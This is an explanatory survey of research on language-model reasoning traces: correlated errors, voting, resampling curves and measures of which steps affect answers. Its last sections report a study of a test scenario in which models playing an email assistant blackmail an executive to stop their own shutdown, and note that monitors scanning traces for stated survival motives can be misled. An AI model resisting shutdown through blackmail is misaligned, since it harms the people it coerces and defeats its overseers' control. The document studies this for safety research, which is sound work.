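Agreement among twelve responses from one model is weaker evidence that a result is correct than agreement among twelve people who worked separately, because the people are unlikely to all make the same mistake. The model's responses are sampled independently, but they all come from the same parameters, so a misconception the model learned in training can appear in every one.

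A standard statistical formula shows how much this matters when averaging estimates:

effective number of responses = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of responses and r is the correlation between their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models make rough numerical estimates, the errors of two responses have a correlation of 0.91 if they come from the same model and 0.59 if they come from different models. Twelve responses from one model are therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates, and one response from each of twelve models to about 1.6. The correlations could be quite different for the steps of a proof, but the example shows that repetition adds little when errors are strongly correlated.

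Parulekar and colleagues found a shared mistake of this kind in responses to a medical question. In six of the twelve traces, the model called a birth defect an omphalocele when it was a gastroschisis, a different defect of the abdominal wall. The final answer was correct, so checking only the answer would have missed the error. The step count made the wrong name look well supported.

Combining explanations can also spread mistakes to other models. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) built explanations sentence by sentence. At each point, two models each generated three short continuations, and a third model selected the one to which it assigned the highest probability. The researchers removed any direct statement of the answer and gave the explanation to five models in place of their own traces.

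On 100 medical calculation problems, shared explanations raised agreement between the models from 25 to 66 per cent, but average accuracy was at most 40 per cent with any of these explanations. Two models cannot both be right more often than either one is, so at most 40 per cent of the pairs agreed on the correct answer. At least 26 per cent must therefore have agreed on a wrong answer, which is about two fifths of all the agreement.

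Training had a similar effect. After reinforcement learning on a small DeepSeek model, agreement among other models given its traces rose from 11 to 39 per cent, but their accuracy stayed at about 30 per cent. People may also miss the difference between agreement and accuracy. In a survey of 15 researchers, the explanations that produced more agreement between models also received better ratings, though the survey compared only four ways of generating explanations.

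### Do mixed pools solve the problem?

The models in Pal and colleagues' experiment all read the same explanation, so their agreement was not independent. Parulekar and colleagues avoided this by using models from different families and never showing one model another's trace. Correct traces shared 28.5 per cent of their steps when they came from different models and 36.9 per cent when they came from the same model. Tan and colleagues found that different models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave only 9.6 per cent of the wrong answers that Qwen2.5-14B gave in every sample.

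Mixing models helped only a little. The graph method scored 69.9 per cent with traces from all four models and 68.9 per cent with traces from the best single model.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, offer an explanation. Suppose two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The probability that both accept it is

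p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In tests of 15 open models, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families. If each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims, pairing models from different families would reduce the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15 per cent would reduce that share to 6.8 per cent. The measured reduction from mixing families was smaller than calculated, from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and a second method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity showed a slight increase.

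Models from different companies can also agree on wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. In Ding's study, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as expected by chance. More accurate models also tend to agree more on their errors, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

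These results look worse than the 9.6 per cent overlap that Tan and colleagues reported, partly because the tests differ. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, so models can easily pick the same one. Tan and colleagues used questions with free-text answers and counted an error as shared only if the second model also repeated it consistently.

A vote cannot succeed if every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 competition mathematics problems and found 17 that no model solved. This was more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would suggest, so low correlations do not guarantee that at least one model in a large pool will be right. It is better to check directly which questions the models fail.

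A mixed pool may be more useful for finding alternatives than for confirming the most popular answer. In the study by Parulekar and colleagues, at least one of the twelve mixed traces was correct for 93.6 per cent of questions, compared with 83 to 87 per cent for twelve traces from a single model. When the vote and the graph method were both wrong, at least one trace still had the correct answer 80 per cent of the time. Some of these correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since most questions had only a few options, so a reader would still have to check the steps behind them.

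## At which points do explanations turn towards different answers?

Comparing finished traces can reveal a step on which they disagree, such as a miscalculated tax, but not whether the model was already likely to give the wrong answer before that step or could still have recovered afterwards. Researchers can measure both by resampling, which means keeping the beginning of a trace fixed and having the model write the rest many times. They use the final answers to estimate the distribution of answers at that point. Repeating this with longer and longer prefixes produces a curve of each answer's estimated probability, from the question alone to the end of the trace.

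The invented figures for the base-16 problem show what such a curve looks like. Half of the traces convert to decimal, and 40 per cent of the others remove the leading zero. Here is the curve for a trace that removes it:

| Text that stays fixed | Continuations ending in 19 | Continuations ending in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 70% | 30% |
| + "Each base-16 digit takes four bits." | 40% | 60% |
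| + "So five digits take 20 places." | 40% | 60% |
| + "The leading zero doesn't count." | 100% | 0% |

This trace has two forking points, where the distribution of answers changes sharply. The first is the choice of method, which makes the correct answer less likely, and the second is the removal of the zero. The curve stays flat at the multiplication because every trace that uses this method includes that step, so the flatness doesn't show that the step is unnecessary.

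Each point on the curve is an average over the possible next steps. For example, the 70 per cent at the start is the average of the 100 per cent after the decimal conversion and the 40 per cent after the four-bit rule. So whenever one possible next step raises the chance of an answer, at least one other must lower it.

### A single name can settle the answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, introduced this kind of analysis and applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Their method, forking-paths analysis, has four stages:

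1. The model writes one response, always taking the most probable token.
2. At each position, the researchers take every next token with a probability of at least 5 per cent, up to a maximum of ten, and have the model write 30 continuations after each one.
3. A second model extracts the final answers.
4. The answers are combined into one distribution per position, in which those that follow a likely token count for more.

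One question depended on which American actress was born on 19 June 1972. Continuations from the first 33 tokens most often gave the correct answer, Robin Tunney. At the next token, the response named Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967, and nearly all continuations from there gave Sara as the answer. When the researchers put "Robin" in the same place, the continuations were completely different. Someone who looked only at the end of the response would have thought the model was almost certain, but its confidence at the first token was only about 40 per cent.

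Some forks were at punctuation marks, which are less obvious places for them than names. In a word problem about electricity use, the most common answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening bracket and $504 if it was "by". Both are wrong; the correct answer, 21, was the most likely at the start but disappeared partway through the explanation.

To count forking points, Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical model that divides a curve into segments and estimates how likely it is that at least one abrupt change occurred. They analysed about 30 questions for each of seven tasks:

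| Task | Questions with at least one forking point |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| Multiple-choice mathematics problems | 30% |
| School-level word problems | 27% |
| Writing a story with one of two given endings | 7% |
| Keeping track of coin flips | 0% |

The top figure is weaker evidence than the number suggests, because in the letter task the curve often showed uncertainty until the model wrote the answer itself, and a change at that point provides little information about the explanation before it. With so few questions per task, the gap between 27 and 43 per cent could also be due to chance.

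Unlikely tokens do not mark the forking points, though they would be convenient markers because a model's token probabilities take no extra work to record. In the GPT-3.5 responses, the correlation between a token's probability and the chance of a fork there was close to zero and, if anything, positive. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) found a similar problem with the entropy of the next-token probabilities. In a trace that a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model wrote for a competition problem, six of the ten positions picked by entropy were in the final stretch, where every continuation was already correct. Many tokens were plausible there, but they differed only in wording.

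That leaves resampling, which is expensive. A single GPT-3.5 response took about a million tokens to analyse, and even then the curves were rough.

### Much of the apparent instability is sampling noise

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of that roughness is real. An AI agent called Silico did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. They used 100 multiple-choice knowledge questions and two models with 8 billion parameters each. They resampled at every token for Llama 3 8B Instruct and at every sentence for a DeepSeek reasoning model, whose traces are much longer. They drew 200 continuations for each likely next token and collected 1.77 billion tokens in total, nearly 9 million per trace.

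The curves look erratic with few continuations per position, but with hundreds they become smooth almost everywhere and change suddenly at only a few forking points.

Random sampling alone can make an explanation appear to turn towards a different answer. If the true chance of an answer is 50 per cent at two neighbouring positions, and each estimate uses 20 continuations, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of 16 percentage points. A jump of that size is therefore common even when the true chance has not changed. The standard error falls to 5 points with 200 continuations at each position, and to about 2 with 1,000.

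To test whether noise explains the roughness, the researchers measured how far apart two estimates of the same distribution were:

distance(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

Here p(a) and q(a) are the two estimated shares of answer a. The distance is the share of continuations that would have to switch answers to turn one distribution into the other. For example, the distance between a 70–30 split and a 50–50 split is 0.20.

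If the differences come only from random draws, the distance should shrink in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of continuations, which gives a straight line with a slope of −0.5 on a graph with two logarithmic axes. The researchers drew 1,000 continuations per position for two questions, split them into separate groups of equal size and compared the groups. The fitted slope was −0.49, and the distances were within about 2 per cent of those expected from random draws. Across all 100 questions, the slopes were slightly shallower, between −0.46 and −0.48.

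A jagged curve based on 20 or 30 continuations per position is therefore weak evidence that the model keeps changing direction or that every word matters. This problem had already appeared in the 2024 study, where the detector reported too many false forking points in nearly flat curves and the researchers had to adjust it by hand.

The same caution applies to the Olmo trace. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* reports eight places in the trace where the estimated chance of a correct answer changed by at least 25 percentage points, with each estimate based on 16 continuations. In a stretch where the true chance stays at 50 per cent, about 22 per cent of pairs of neighbouring estimates would differ by that much through luck alone, so some of the eight changes may not be real.

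A curve can be smooth while the answer is still unsettled, though. If 60 per cent of continuations end in 19 and 40 per cent in 20 at every position until the last few, the curve is flat, but two people who each ask the question once will get different answers 48 per cent of the time.

### Getting a usable curve from fewer continuations

Since neighbouring positions usually have nearly the same distribution, a large sample mostly measures the same thing again and again. Bigelow and colleagues use this to smooth curves based on small samples:

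1. Software looks for forking points and divides the trace there. It adds a boundary only if this improves the fit by more than a set penalty.
2. Within each segment, it pools the answers from neighbouring positions, giving more weight to closer ones. It never pools across a boundary, because that would blur the fork.
3. It chooses the penalty and the width of the pooling by hiding a fifth of the continuations at a time and checking which settings predict them best.

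The table shows the savings for the Llama model. A value of 5 means that unsmoothed counts would need five times as many continuations to be equally accurate.

| Continuations per position | Resampling at every token | Resampling at every fourth token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Thirty continuations at every fourth token are thus worth about 100 once smoothed. With 100 to begin with, smoothing at that spacing adds nothing.

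Smoothing works worst near the forking points, which matter most. Within ten tokens on either side of each fork, it helped when every change of at least 0.10 counted as a fork, but made no difference when the threshold was 0.15. For changes of at least 0.20, which were found in 21 questions, it was slightly worse than using the raw counts. This is probably because a boundary placed a token or two off mixes answers from both sides of the fork, which causes a larger error when the change is larger.

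Wide spacing causes a similar problem. With 30 continuations per position, the average error near forks rose from 0.067 with resampling at every fourth token to 0.094 at every eighth and 0.159 at every sixteenth. At wider spacings the error stopped rising, because the fork had effectively been missed. A sensible compromise is to make a smoothed pass over the whole trace that uses little compute, then resample at every token around each suspected fork and use the raw counts there.

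The error ranges on the smoothed curves are also much too narrow. Ranges that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time did so only 48 to 64 per cent of the time, and the researchers advise against using them. The results also may not extend to long traces. The continuations had at most 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for the DeepSeek model, while traces for competition problems often run to many thousands.

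### The chance of a correct answer along a trace

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, a study from Apple, follow only the correct answer. They define the *potential* of a prefix as the probability that the model answers correctly if it continues from there, and estimate it as

potential(prefix) = correct continuations / all continuations

with 128 continuations at each point. The cost is roughly half the number of continuations, times the number of points, times the length of the trace. For 20 points on a trace of 4,000 tokens, that comes to about 5 million tokens.

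The researchers had six models answer each of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME 128 times. They kept the correct responses to problems that the model did not always solve, divided each into 20 pieces and looked for four patterns:

- An *insight* is a rise of more than 40 percentage points from one piece to the next, not counting the end of the trace.
- A *tangent* is a fall of at least 30 points, over any number of pieces.
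- A *late spike* occurs when the potential is still below 5 per cent just before the last piece.
- A curve is *monotone* if it never falls by more than 10 points from one piece to the next.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Insights | Tangents | Late spikes | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 40% | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 62% | 9.5% | 14% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 46% | 33% | 6% | 15% |
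| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 37% | 40% | 5% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Yes | 55% | 41% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 36% | 18% | 0% | 36% |

Between a third and two thirds of the correct traces contain an insight, which suggests that much of a problem's difficulty lies in a few steps. Insights are harder to compare between models, because a model that already solves a problem 70 per cent of the time cannot gain another 40 points unless it first loses some. A strong model may therefore have fewer insights simply because it starts higher. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that tangents are more common in reasoning models. Model family seems to matter at least as much, since the two Llama models, which are not reasoning models, had about as many tangents as Qwen3-0.6B and far more than Qwen3-32B.

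Sampling noise also affects the last column. With 128 continuations at each point, a curve whose true value stayed at 50 per cent would still show at least one fall of more than 10 points about two-thirds of the time. The noise is much smaller near 0 and 100 per cent, so it can't account for the whole column, but it probably makes the share of monotone curves too low. Insights and tangents are too large for noise of this size to explain.

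The steps that raise the potential are not always the ones a person would find hard. One problem describes a walk at two speeds with a stop at a coffee shop. A small Qwen model reliably set up the equations and solved them for the speed, so these steps barely raised the potential. Most of the gain came afterwards, when the model put the speed back into an equation to get the number of minutes. In a trace for another problem, the potential rose sharply at the word "corresponding", just before the model listed the numbers it needed. Without that word, the model tended to continue with unnecessary calculations and get the numbers wrong.

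Late spikes in potential are mostly guesses. In one trace, Qwen3-0.6B reasoned at length without raising its potential, then gave the correct answer, 80, while stating that its earlier reasoning did not support it. A check of the answer alone would have counted this as a success. Such cases made up under 2 per cent for every model on an easier set of mathematics problems. They made up 18 to 19 per cent for the two models tested on graduate-level science questions with four options, where a random guess is right a quarter of the time. The researchers raised the cut-off from 5 to 25 per cent for those questions.

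### Why successful traces improve on average

Bachmann and colleagues also prove that, among responses that end correctly, the average potential never falls from one token to the next. This follows from looking only at correct responses and would hold even if the steps were coin flips, so it does not by itself support their interpretation that a trace accumulates evidence for the answer.

Suppose 100 responses have reached a point where the chance of success is 0.5. The next step takes this chance to 0.9 in half of them and to 0.1 in the other half:

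| Chance of success after the step | Responses | Succeed | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Over all 100 responses, the average chance of success after the step is still 0.5. Among the 50 that succeed, it is (45 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1) / 50, or 0.82. Among the 50 that fail, it is 0.18. The step did not raise the overall average, but the successful responses appear to have improved by 32 points because that group excludes most of the responses that took the bad turn.

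The general rule is short. Let V be the potential before the step and V′ the potential after it. A response that reaches a given V′ succeeds with probability V′, so higher values are over-represented among the successes in exactly that proportion. Their average is

average of V′ among successes = average of V′² / V = V + variance of V′ / V

In the example, the variance is 0.4², or 0.16, so the average among successes is 0.5 + 0.16 / 0.5 = 0.82. A variance cannot be negative, so this average cannot fall. It stays the same only if every possible next step leaves the potential unchanged.

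The curve for a single trace can still fall. In the example, one in ten successes passed through the branch with a 0.1 chance of success. Falling curves are consistent with the theoretical result of Bachmann and colleagues, which is only about the average, although Bachmann and colleagues describe these curves as going against it.

If someone collects only correct traces, confidence would grow along them whether or not the steps were any good. A better test compares a step with what else the model might have written at the same point, here 0.9 with 0.1. Another is to give the text to a different model. Bachmann and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B the first part of traces by two stronger models, and as little as 20 per cent of a trace noticeably raised its accuracy on the 2025 AIME. That gain can't come from selecting the small model's own successes.

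### Wrong answers can settle early

Potential is of little use for asking when a *wrong* answer became likely, since it lumps all wrong answers together. For this, Bachmann and colleagues define *stability*, the share of continuations that reach the same answer as the original response:

stability(prefix) = continuations with the original answer / all continuations

If the original answer was correct, stability and potential are the same number. If it was wrong, high stability early in the trace means the model was already likely to make that mistake. Bachmann and colleagues found that wrong answers can have stability curves much like those of correct ones, and can be settled very early. They show these curves for only two small Qwen models, with one problem each, so it is unclear how often this happens.

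Iwase and colleagues regenerated the ends of traces and found that correct answers were, on average, more stable than wrong ones. Correct answers returned more often on problems that the model usually solved, while wrong answers returned at about the same rate however often the model solved the problem. Once a trace has gone wrong, a late recovery therefore seems hardly more likely on an easy problem than on a hard one.

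Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, looked at where failed traces go wrong. They took incorrect Qwen3-4B traces for 2026 AIME problems, cut each at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each point. In the examples they print, the model often still reaches the correct answer from the early prefixes, but then the success rate drops sharply and stays low.

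They next tried to help the model recover after the cut. Adding "Wait", "Solve with a different way." or unrelated words such as "turtle" to the model's own text barely changed the success rate. Sending the same words as a new message from the user raised it substantially. A low potential therefore describes what happens if the model carries on without intervention. The model may still solve the problem with the same faulty text in front of it if something outside the trace prompts it to change direction.

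### Asking for the answer early

Another way to follow a trace is to cut it after each step and have the model answer immediately. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) calls this *forced answer completion*. The method adds the marker that ends the model's thinking and the opening words of an answer, and the model completes the rest. This takes a few tokens at each point, whereas resampling may take thousands for each continuation.

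The two methods measure different things, because a forced answer can look settled when the model could still reach a different one if it continued. In the invented example, if someone interrupts the base-16 trace after "So five digits take 20 places", the model will probably answer 20. If the model can continue, 40 per cent of the traces remove the zero and answer 19.

Studies that force answers partway through the reasoning disagree about when models settle on an answer, partly because the studies define settling differently. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that, across three model families and four reasoning tasks, the probability of the final answer typically rises sharply after a single step. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about images. In 33.8 per cent of them, the wrong option already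 ranked first halfway through the trace and stayed first.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) puts the moment much later. It counts a model as committed to the correct answer only from the point after which every forced answer is correct, and by that standard most traces settle near the end. The rule is strict because one wrong answer late in a trace moves the commitment point to after that answer, however many correct ones came before. A looser rule, such as nine correct answers out of ten, could put the point earlier in the same traces.

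## Does a step that keeps coming back affect the answer?

How often a step recurs and how much it affects the answer are separate properties. The base-16 problem, with the invented figures from earlier sections, has an example of every combination:

| | Changes the chance of answering 19 | Hardly changes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Common step** | "Convert to decimal": in half of the traces, all of which end in 19 | Repeating the question at the start |
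| **Rare step** | "The leading zero doesn't count": in one trace in five, and it raises the chance from 40 to 100 per cent | "I don't have a calculator here" |

A recurrence rate shows how often a step comes back, but not whether it affects the answer. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) makes a similar distinction between steps the answer depends on and steps the model writes out when the earlier text already determines the answer. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the trace and see whether the answers change too.

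### Replacing one step

Bogdan and colleagues measure a step's effect by comparing the answers that follow it with the answers that follow a different step in the same place. They call this *counterfactual importance*:

1. Keep the trace up to and including the step, and have the model write 100 continuations.
2. Cut the trace just before the step, and have the model write another 100.
3. From the second set, discard the continuations that begin with a sentence of much the same meaning, which here means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.
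4. Compare the two distributions of final answers.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

importance = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that give answer a when a different step replaces the original, and q(a) is the share when the original step stays. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit.

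Suppose 80 per cent of continuations answer 19 and 20 per cent answer 20 when the step stays, and these shares become 40 and 60 per cent when it is missing. With natural logarithms, the importance is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.2), or 0.38. This number does not show whether the step made the right answer more or less likely, so it helps to report the percentages as well. If an answer appears only when the step is missing, q(a) is 0 and the divergence is infinite. Adding a small amount to every count avoids this.

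### Plans and doubts matter more than calculations

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to ten difficult mathematics problems, using one correct and one incorrect trace for each. GPT-4o sorted the sentences in these 20 traces into eight types. Calculations were the most common at 33 per cent, followed by recalled facts (20 per cent), plans (16 per cent) and expressions of doubt, including backtracking (14 per cent).

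Plans and doubts had the greatest counterfactual importance. Calculations and recalled facts had less, although together they made up more than half of the sentences.

When the researchers instead forced an answer after each sentence, a measure they call *forced-answer importance*, the order changed and calculations caused the largest shifts. This makes sense because a model that has to answer immediately can use the result of a calculation only if the result is already written down. If the model can continue, it will usually do the calculation anyway once it has chosen a method. Forced answers therefore attribute the effect to the step that produces the result, rather than to the step that made the calculation likely, as resampling does.

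A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern as the original Qwen model. This is only modest confirmation, since both models had learned from the responses of DeepSeek's R1 and the researchers tested both on the same ten problems.

Calculations appeared more influential in a larger study. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) looked for steps that changed the chance of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In correct responses from Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode on, calculations and doubts were the types of step that most often had this effect. A model this small may make more arithmetic mistakes, so getting a calculation right could matter more. Du and colleagues also divided traces at blank lines rather than between sentences, so one of their calculation steps can contain several sentences.

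### The turning point in the base-16 trace

In the base-16 trace, the share of continuations that reach the correct answer falls steadily as the model reaches 20 and begins to express doubt about it. It then rises sharply at the sentence that proposes calculating the decimal value instead. No other sentence in the trace has higher counterfactual importance.

This sentence contains no calculation and does not mention 19. Forcing an answer at this point gives an accuracy of 0, so the forced-answer test misses the turning point.

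Bogdan and colleagues print five alternatives, two of which led to the correct answer. One of these two, the proposal to convert to decimal first, means nearly the same as the original sentence, so it should not count as a replacement. Whether the software discards it, however, depends on its cosine similarity.

The researchers also tested which earlier sentences the model was using as it wrote. A model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. They blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the probabilities of later words changed. Blocking the sentence expressing doubt about the first answer, 20, strongly affected the later sentence that gives 19 as the new result, and the explanation about leading zeros more than 50 sentences later. The doubt seems to have contributed to the eventual explanation.

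The model was never trained with attention blocked, so the results of blocking it need checking against another method. They agreed in direction with the resampling results for 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

### A step can affect other steps

Some steps recur because an earlier step makes them likely. Bogdan and colleagues measure this by counting how often a later sentence appears, in any wording, when an earlier one stays and when a different one replaces it:

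effect on a later sentence = P(it appears | earlier sentence kept) − P(it appears | earlier sentence replaced)

One example is a problem that asks how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a book numbered from 1 to 488. The model planned to count the 4s in the units place, which made the sentence "Starting with the 4's" 39 percentage points more likely. It later got a difference of 89 and wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference," which made it 32 percentage points more likely to decide to go through every step again.

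The correct difference is 90. The model had counted 48 fours in the units place when there are 49. Near the end it returned to check the hundreds place, where it had made no mistake, and this made its final-answer sentence 41 points more likely. The recurring check mainly helped end the trace and did not correct the answer.

### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

The wording of a step is a poor guide to its effect on the answer. Du and colleagues describe two sentences from one trace for a geometry problem. The first, in which the model suspects an error in the problem setup and decides to check again, had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer. The second, in which it suspects an error in the coordinates of point A, uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52 to 94 per cent. A procedure that groups steps by meaning could easily put both in one group called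 "checks for an error" and give it a high recurrence rate.

Other language models also had difficulty identifying the influential steps from the text. In tests by Du and colleagues, large models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Training a model for the task helped a good deal with incorrect responses but much less with correct ones.

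Asking the model whether a step affects its answer isn't a reliable way to find out. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) deleted single words from the text before a given point and identified the deletions that changed the most probable next word. They then asked the same model whether each of these deletions would make a difference. Depending on the model and the task, it wrongly said no for 11 to 80 per cent of these words.

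In one case the deleted word was "and". Without it, the probability of "complete" fell from 14.4 to 8.5 per cent, so "significant", at 12.1 per cent, became the most probable next word. The two words were already close in probability, and changing the next word does not necessarily change the answer. Still, the example shows that a word can influence a trace without being a reason for anything in it. Human annotators judged 87 per cent of a sample of such words unnecessary to the reasoning.

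### The blind spot: steps that appear in every response

Resampling can measure a step's effect only by comparing responses that contain the step with responses that don't. If the step appears in every response, resampling can't detect its effect, even if the answer depends on it completely.

The problem begins well before a step becomes universal. Let p be the share of continuations that write the step at a given point. The chance of the answer just before that point is an average over the continuations with the step and those without it:

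chance before = p × (chance with the step) + (1 − p) × (chance without it)

Subtracting this from the chance with the step gives the change that a curve of the answer's probability would show:

visible change = (1 − p) × (chance with the step − chance without it)

Suppose the model gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time with the step and 10 per cent of the time without it. The visible change then depends heavily on how common the step is:

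| Share of continuations with the step | Chance before the step | Visible change |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 64 points |
| 50% | 50% | 40 points |
| 95% | 86% | 4 points |
| 100% | 90% | 0 points |

The step is equally necessary in every row. Du and colleagues measure importance by the visible change, so with their 10-point threshold they would count this step as influential in the first two rows and uninformative in the last two. A high recurrence rate can therefore make a step look unimportant.

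Counterfactual importance partly avoids this, because it discards the continuations that repeat the step. But if 95 per cent repeat it, only five of 100 remain, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates from fewer than about ten are unreliable. Getting ten would take 200 continuations if 95 per cent repeat the step, and 1,000 if 99 per cent do. If all of them repeat it, resampling cannot show what happens without the step. This was the case in the puzzle about the smallest value of x² + y², where every trace included the observation that x and y must be equal.

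Recurrence also affects the comparison between types of step. When Bogdan and colleagues resampled calculations, the model often wrote much the same sentence again. It replaced plans and doubts with something different much more often. The low importance of calculations therefore doesn't mean that the model could do without them.

The same problem can lead to wrong conclusions about whole traces. In 61 per cent of the responses from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking on, the correct answer was more likely than not at every step, compared with 24 per cent with thinking off. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking helps by ensuring that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But the continuations from the first step contain all the later reasoning, so a model that always carries out the same necessary calculation would also have a high chance of success from the start.

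### Deleting steps instead of replacing them

Deleting a step does not require an alternative to it, so this method works even on steps that appear in every response. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) deleted steps from the traces of five reasoning models on two collections of mathematics problems. They kept only problems that the model usually got wrong when it had to answer without a trace, so the reasoning as a whole was necessary.

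They then cut each trace at the point where the model could already give the correct answer, removed steps that only stated that answer, and deleted as many of the remaining steps as possible. After each deletion, they had the model answer five times and kept the deletion only if at least four answers were correct. The shortened trace also had to remain reasonably probable as text, which rules out traces that succeed only because they give the answer away.

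When the researchers used the model's internal activity to choose the order in which to delete steps, an average of 18 to 31 per cent of the steps were left. Deleting in random order left only slightly more, 22 to 33 per cent, but an order chosen by Gemini 2.5 Pro left 31 to 43 per cent. The order would hardly matter if every trace had a single indispensable set of steps, so many traces probably contain several sets that are each sufficient.

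If the model still answers correctly after a step is deleted, it can do without the written step, but the step may have affected the original answer. For example, the model can answer correctly without the line about 20 places if the trace still contains the later line "minus the leading zero, that is 19 places". But the earlier line may have led the model to account for the zero when it first wrote the trace. Forcing an immediate answer also hides this kind of effect, as it did for the proposal to convert to decimal.

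### Removing a step until it stays away

Replacing a step once can fail to show whether it matters, because the model can return to the same idea a few sentences later. If someone replaces "So five digits take 20 places", the model might begin with a remark about binary and then multiply five by four anyway. The answers would hardly change, and the multiplication would wrongly seem unimportant.

Macar and colleagues therefore remove the idea repeatedly. After each removal, software searches the new text for the sentence most similar to the original. If the similarity is above a cut-off, the model writes a new continuation from the place where the idea came back. A step's *resilience* is the number of removals needed before the idea stops coming back.

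If the idea returns with the same probability r after every removal, the average number of removals is

resilience = 1 / (1 − r)

A step that returns half the time after being removed takes two removals on average to eliminate, and one that returns 90 per cent of the time takes ten. This resilience to removal differs from the recurrence rate, which is how often a step appears across responses. A step can be common because it appears early in most traces, yet disappear after one removal.

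To measure the effect of the idea, Macar and colleagues compare the answers when the original sentence is present with the answers from continuations in which nothing similar appears at any later point. They use the same KL divergence as before, but take p(a) only from these continuations, and call the result *counterfactual++ importance*.

The stricter rule selects continuations by what happens later in them. Continuations without a given idea may also differ in other ways, such as being shorter, and those differences can cause part of the measured effect.

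### Does a stated wish to survive lead to blackmail?

Macar and colleagues used these measures to test whether a model's stated motive drives its decision. They used a scenario that Anthropic published in 2025, in which the model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a fictional company. The emails reveal that the chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and plans to wipe Alex at 5 p.m. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair unless Johnson cancels the wipe.

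The traces often contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which seem to explain the threat. For each of four open reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and resampled 100 times from every sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the wipe to explicit blackmail.

Self-preservation statements were the least resilient type of sentence in all four models, disappearing after about one to four removals. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, this would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points. Two sets of 100 continuations from the same evenly split distribution would diverge by about 0.01 on average by chance, so values this small are not evidence of an effect.

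Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing an email that threatens to expose the affair, had a clearly greater effect than other types. With the simpler measure, which replaces a sentence only once, all types looked about equally important.

The way the stricter measure works explains some of the gap between plans and motives. A trace is unlikely to end in a threat to Johnson if nothing in it resembles a plan to threaten him, but it can easily contain a threat without any statement about survival. The low figure for self-preservation is therefore more informative than the high figure for planning. A separate test also supports the low figure, since inserting statements of self-preservation into traces barely changed the rate of blackmail, whether the statements were artificial or the model's own.

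These results are good evidence against taking the stated motive at face value. In this scenario, the models would have chosen blackmail about as often without writing that they wanted to survive. Someone who monitors traces for such statements would be looking at the wrong sentences, and might be falsely reassured by a trace that has none.

These results do not rule out self-preservation as a motive. The emails about the wipe stay in the prompt throughout, and a model can act on them without stating a motive. Preventing the wipe is also an implicit aim of many of the plans. Macar and colleagues describe their result as a null finding, not as definitive evidence about self-preservation. A more direct test would remove the plan to wipe Alex from the emails and compare how often the models choose blackmail with and without it.

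### Sentences inserted by hand

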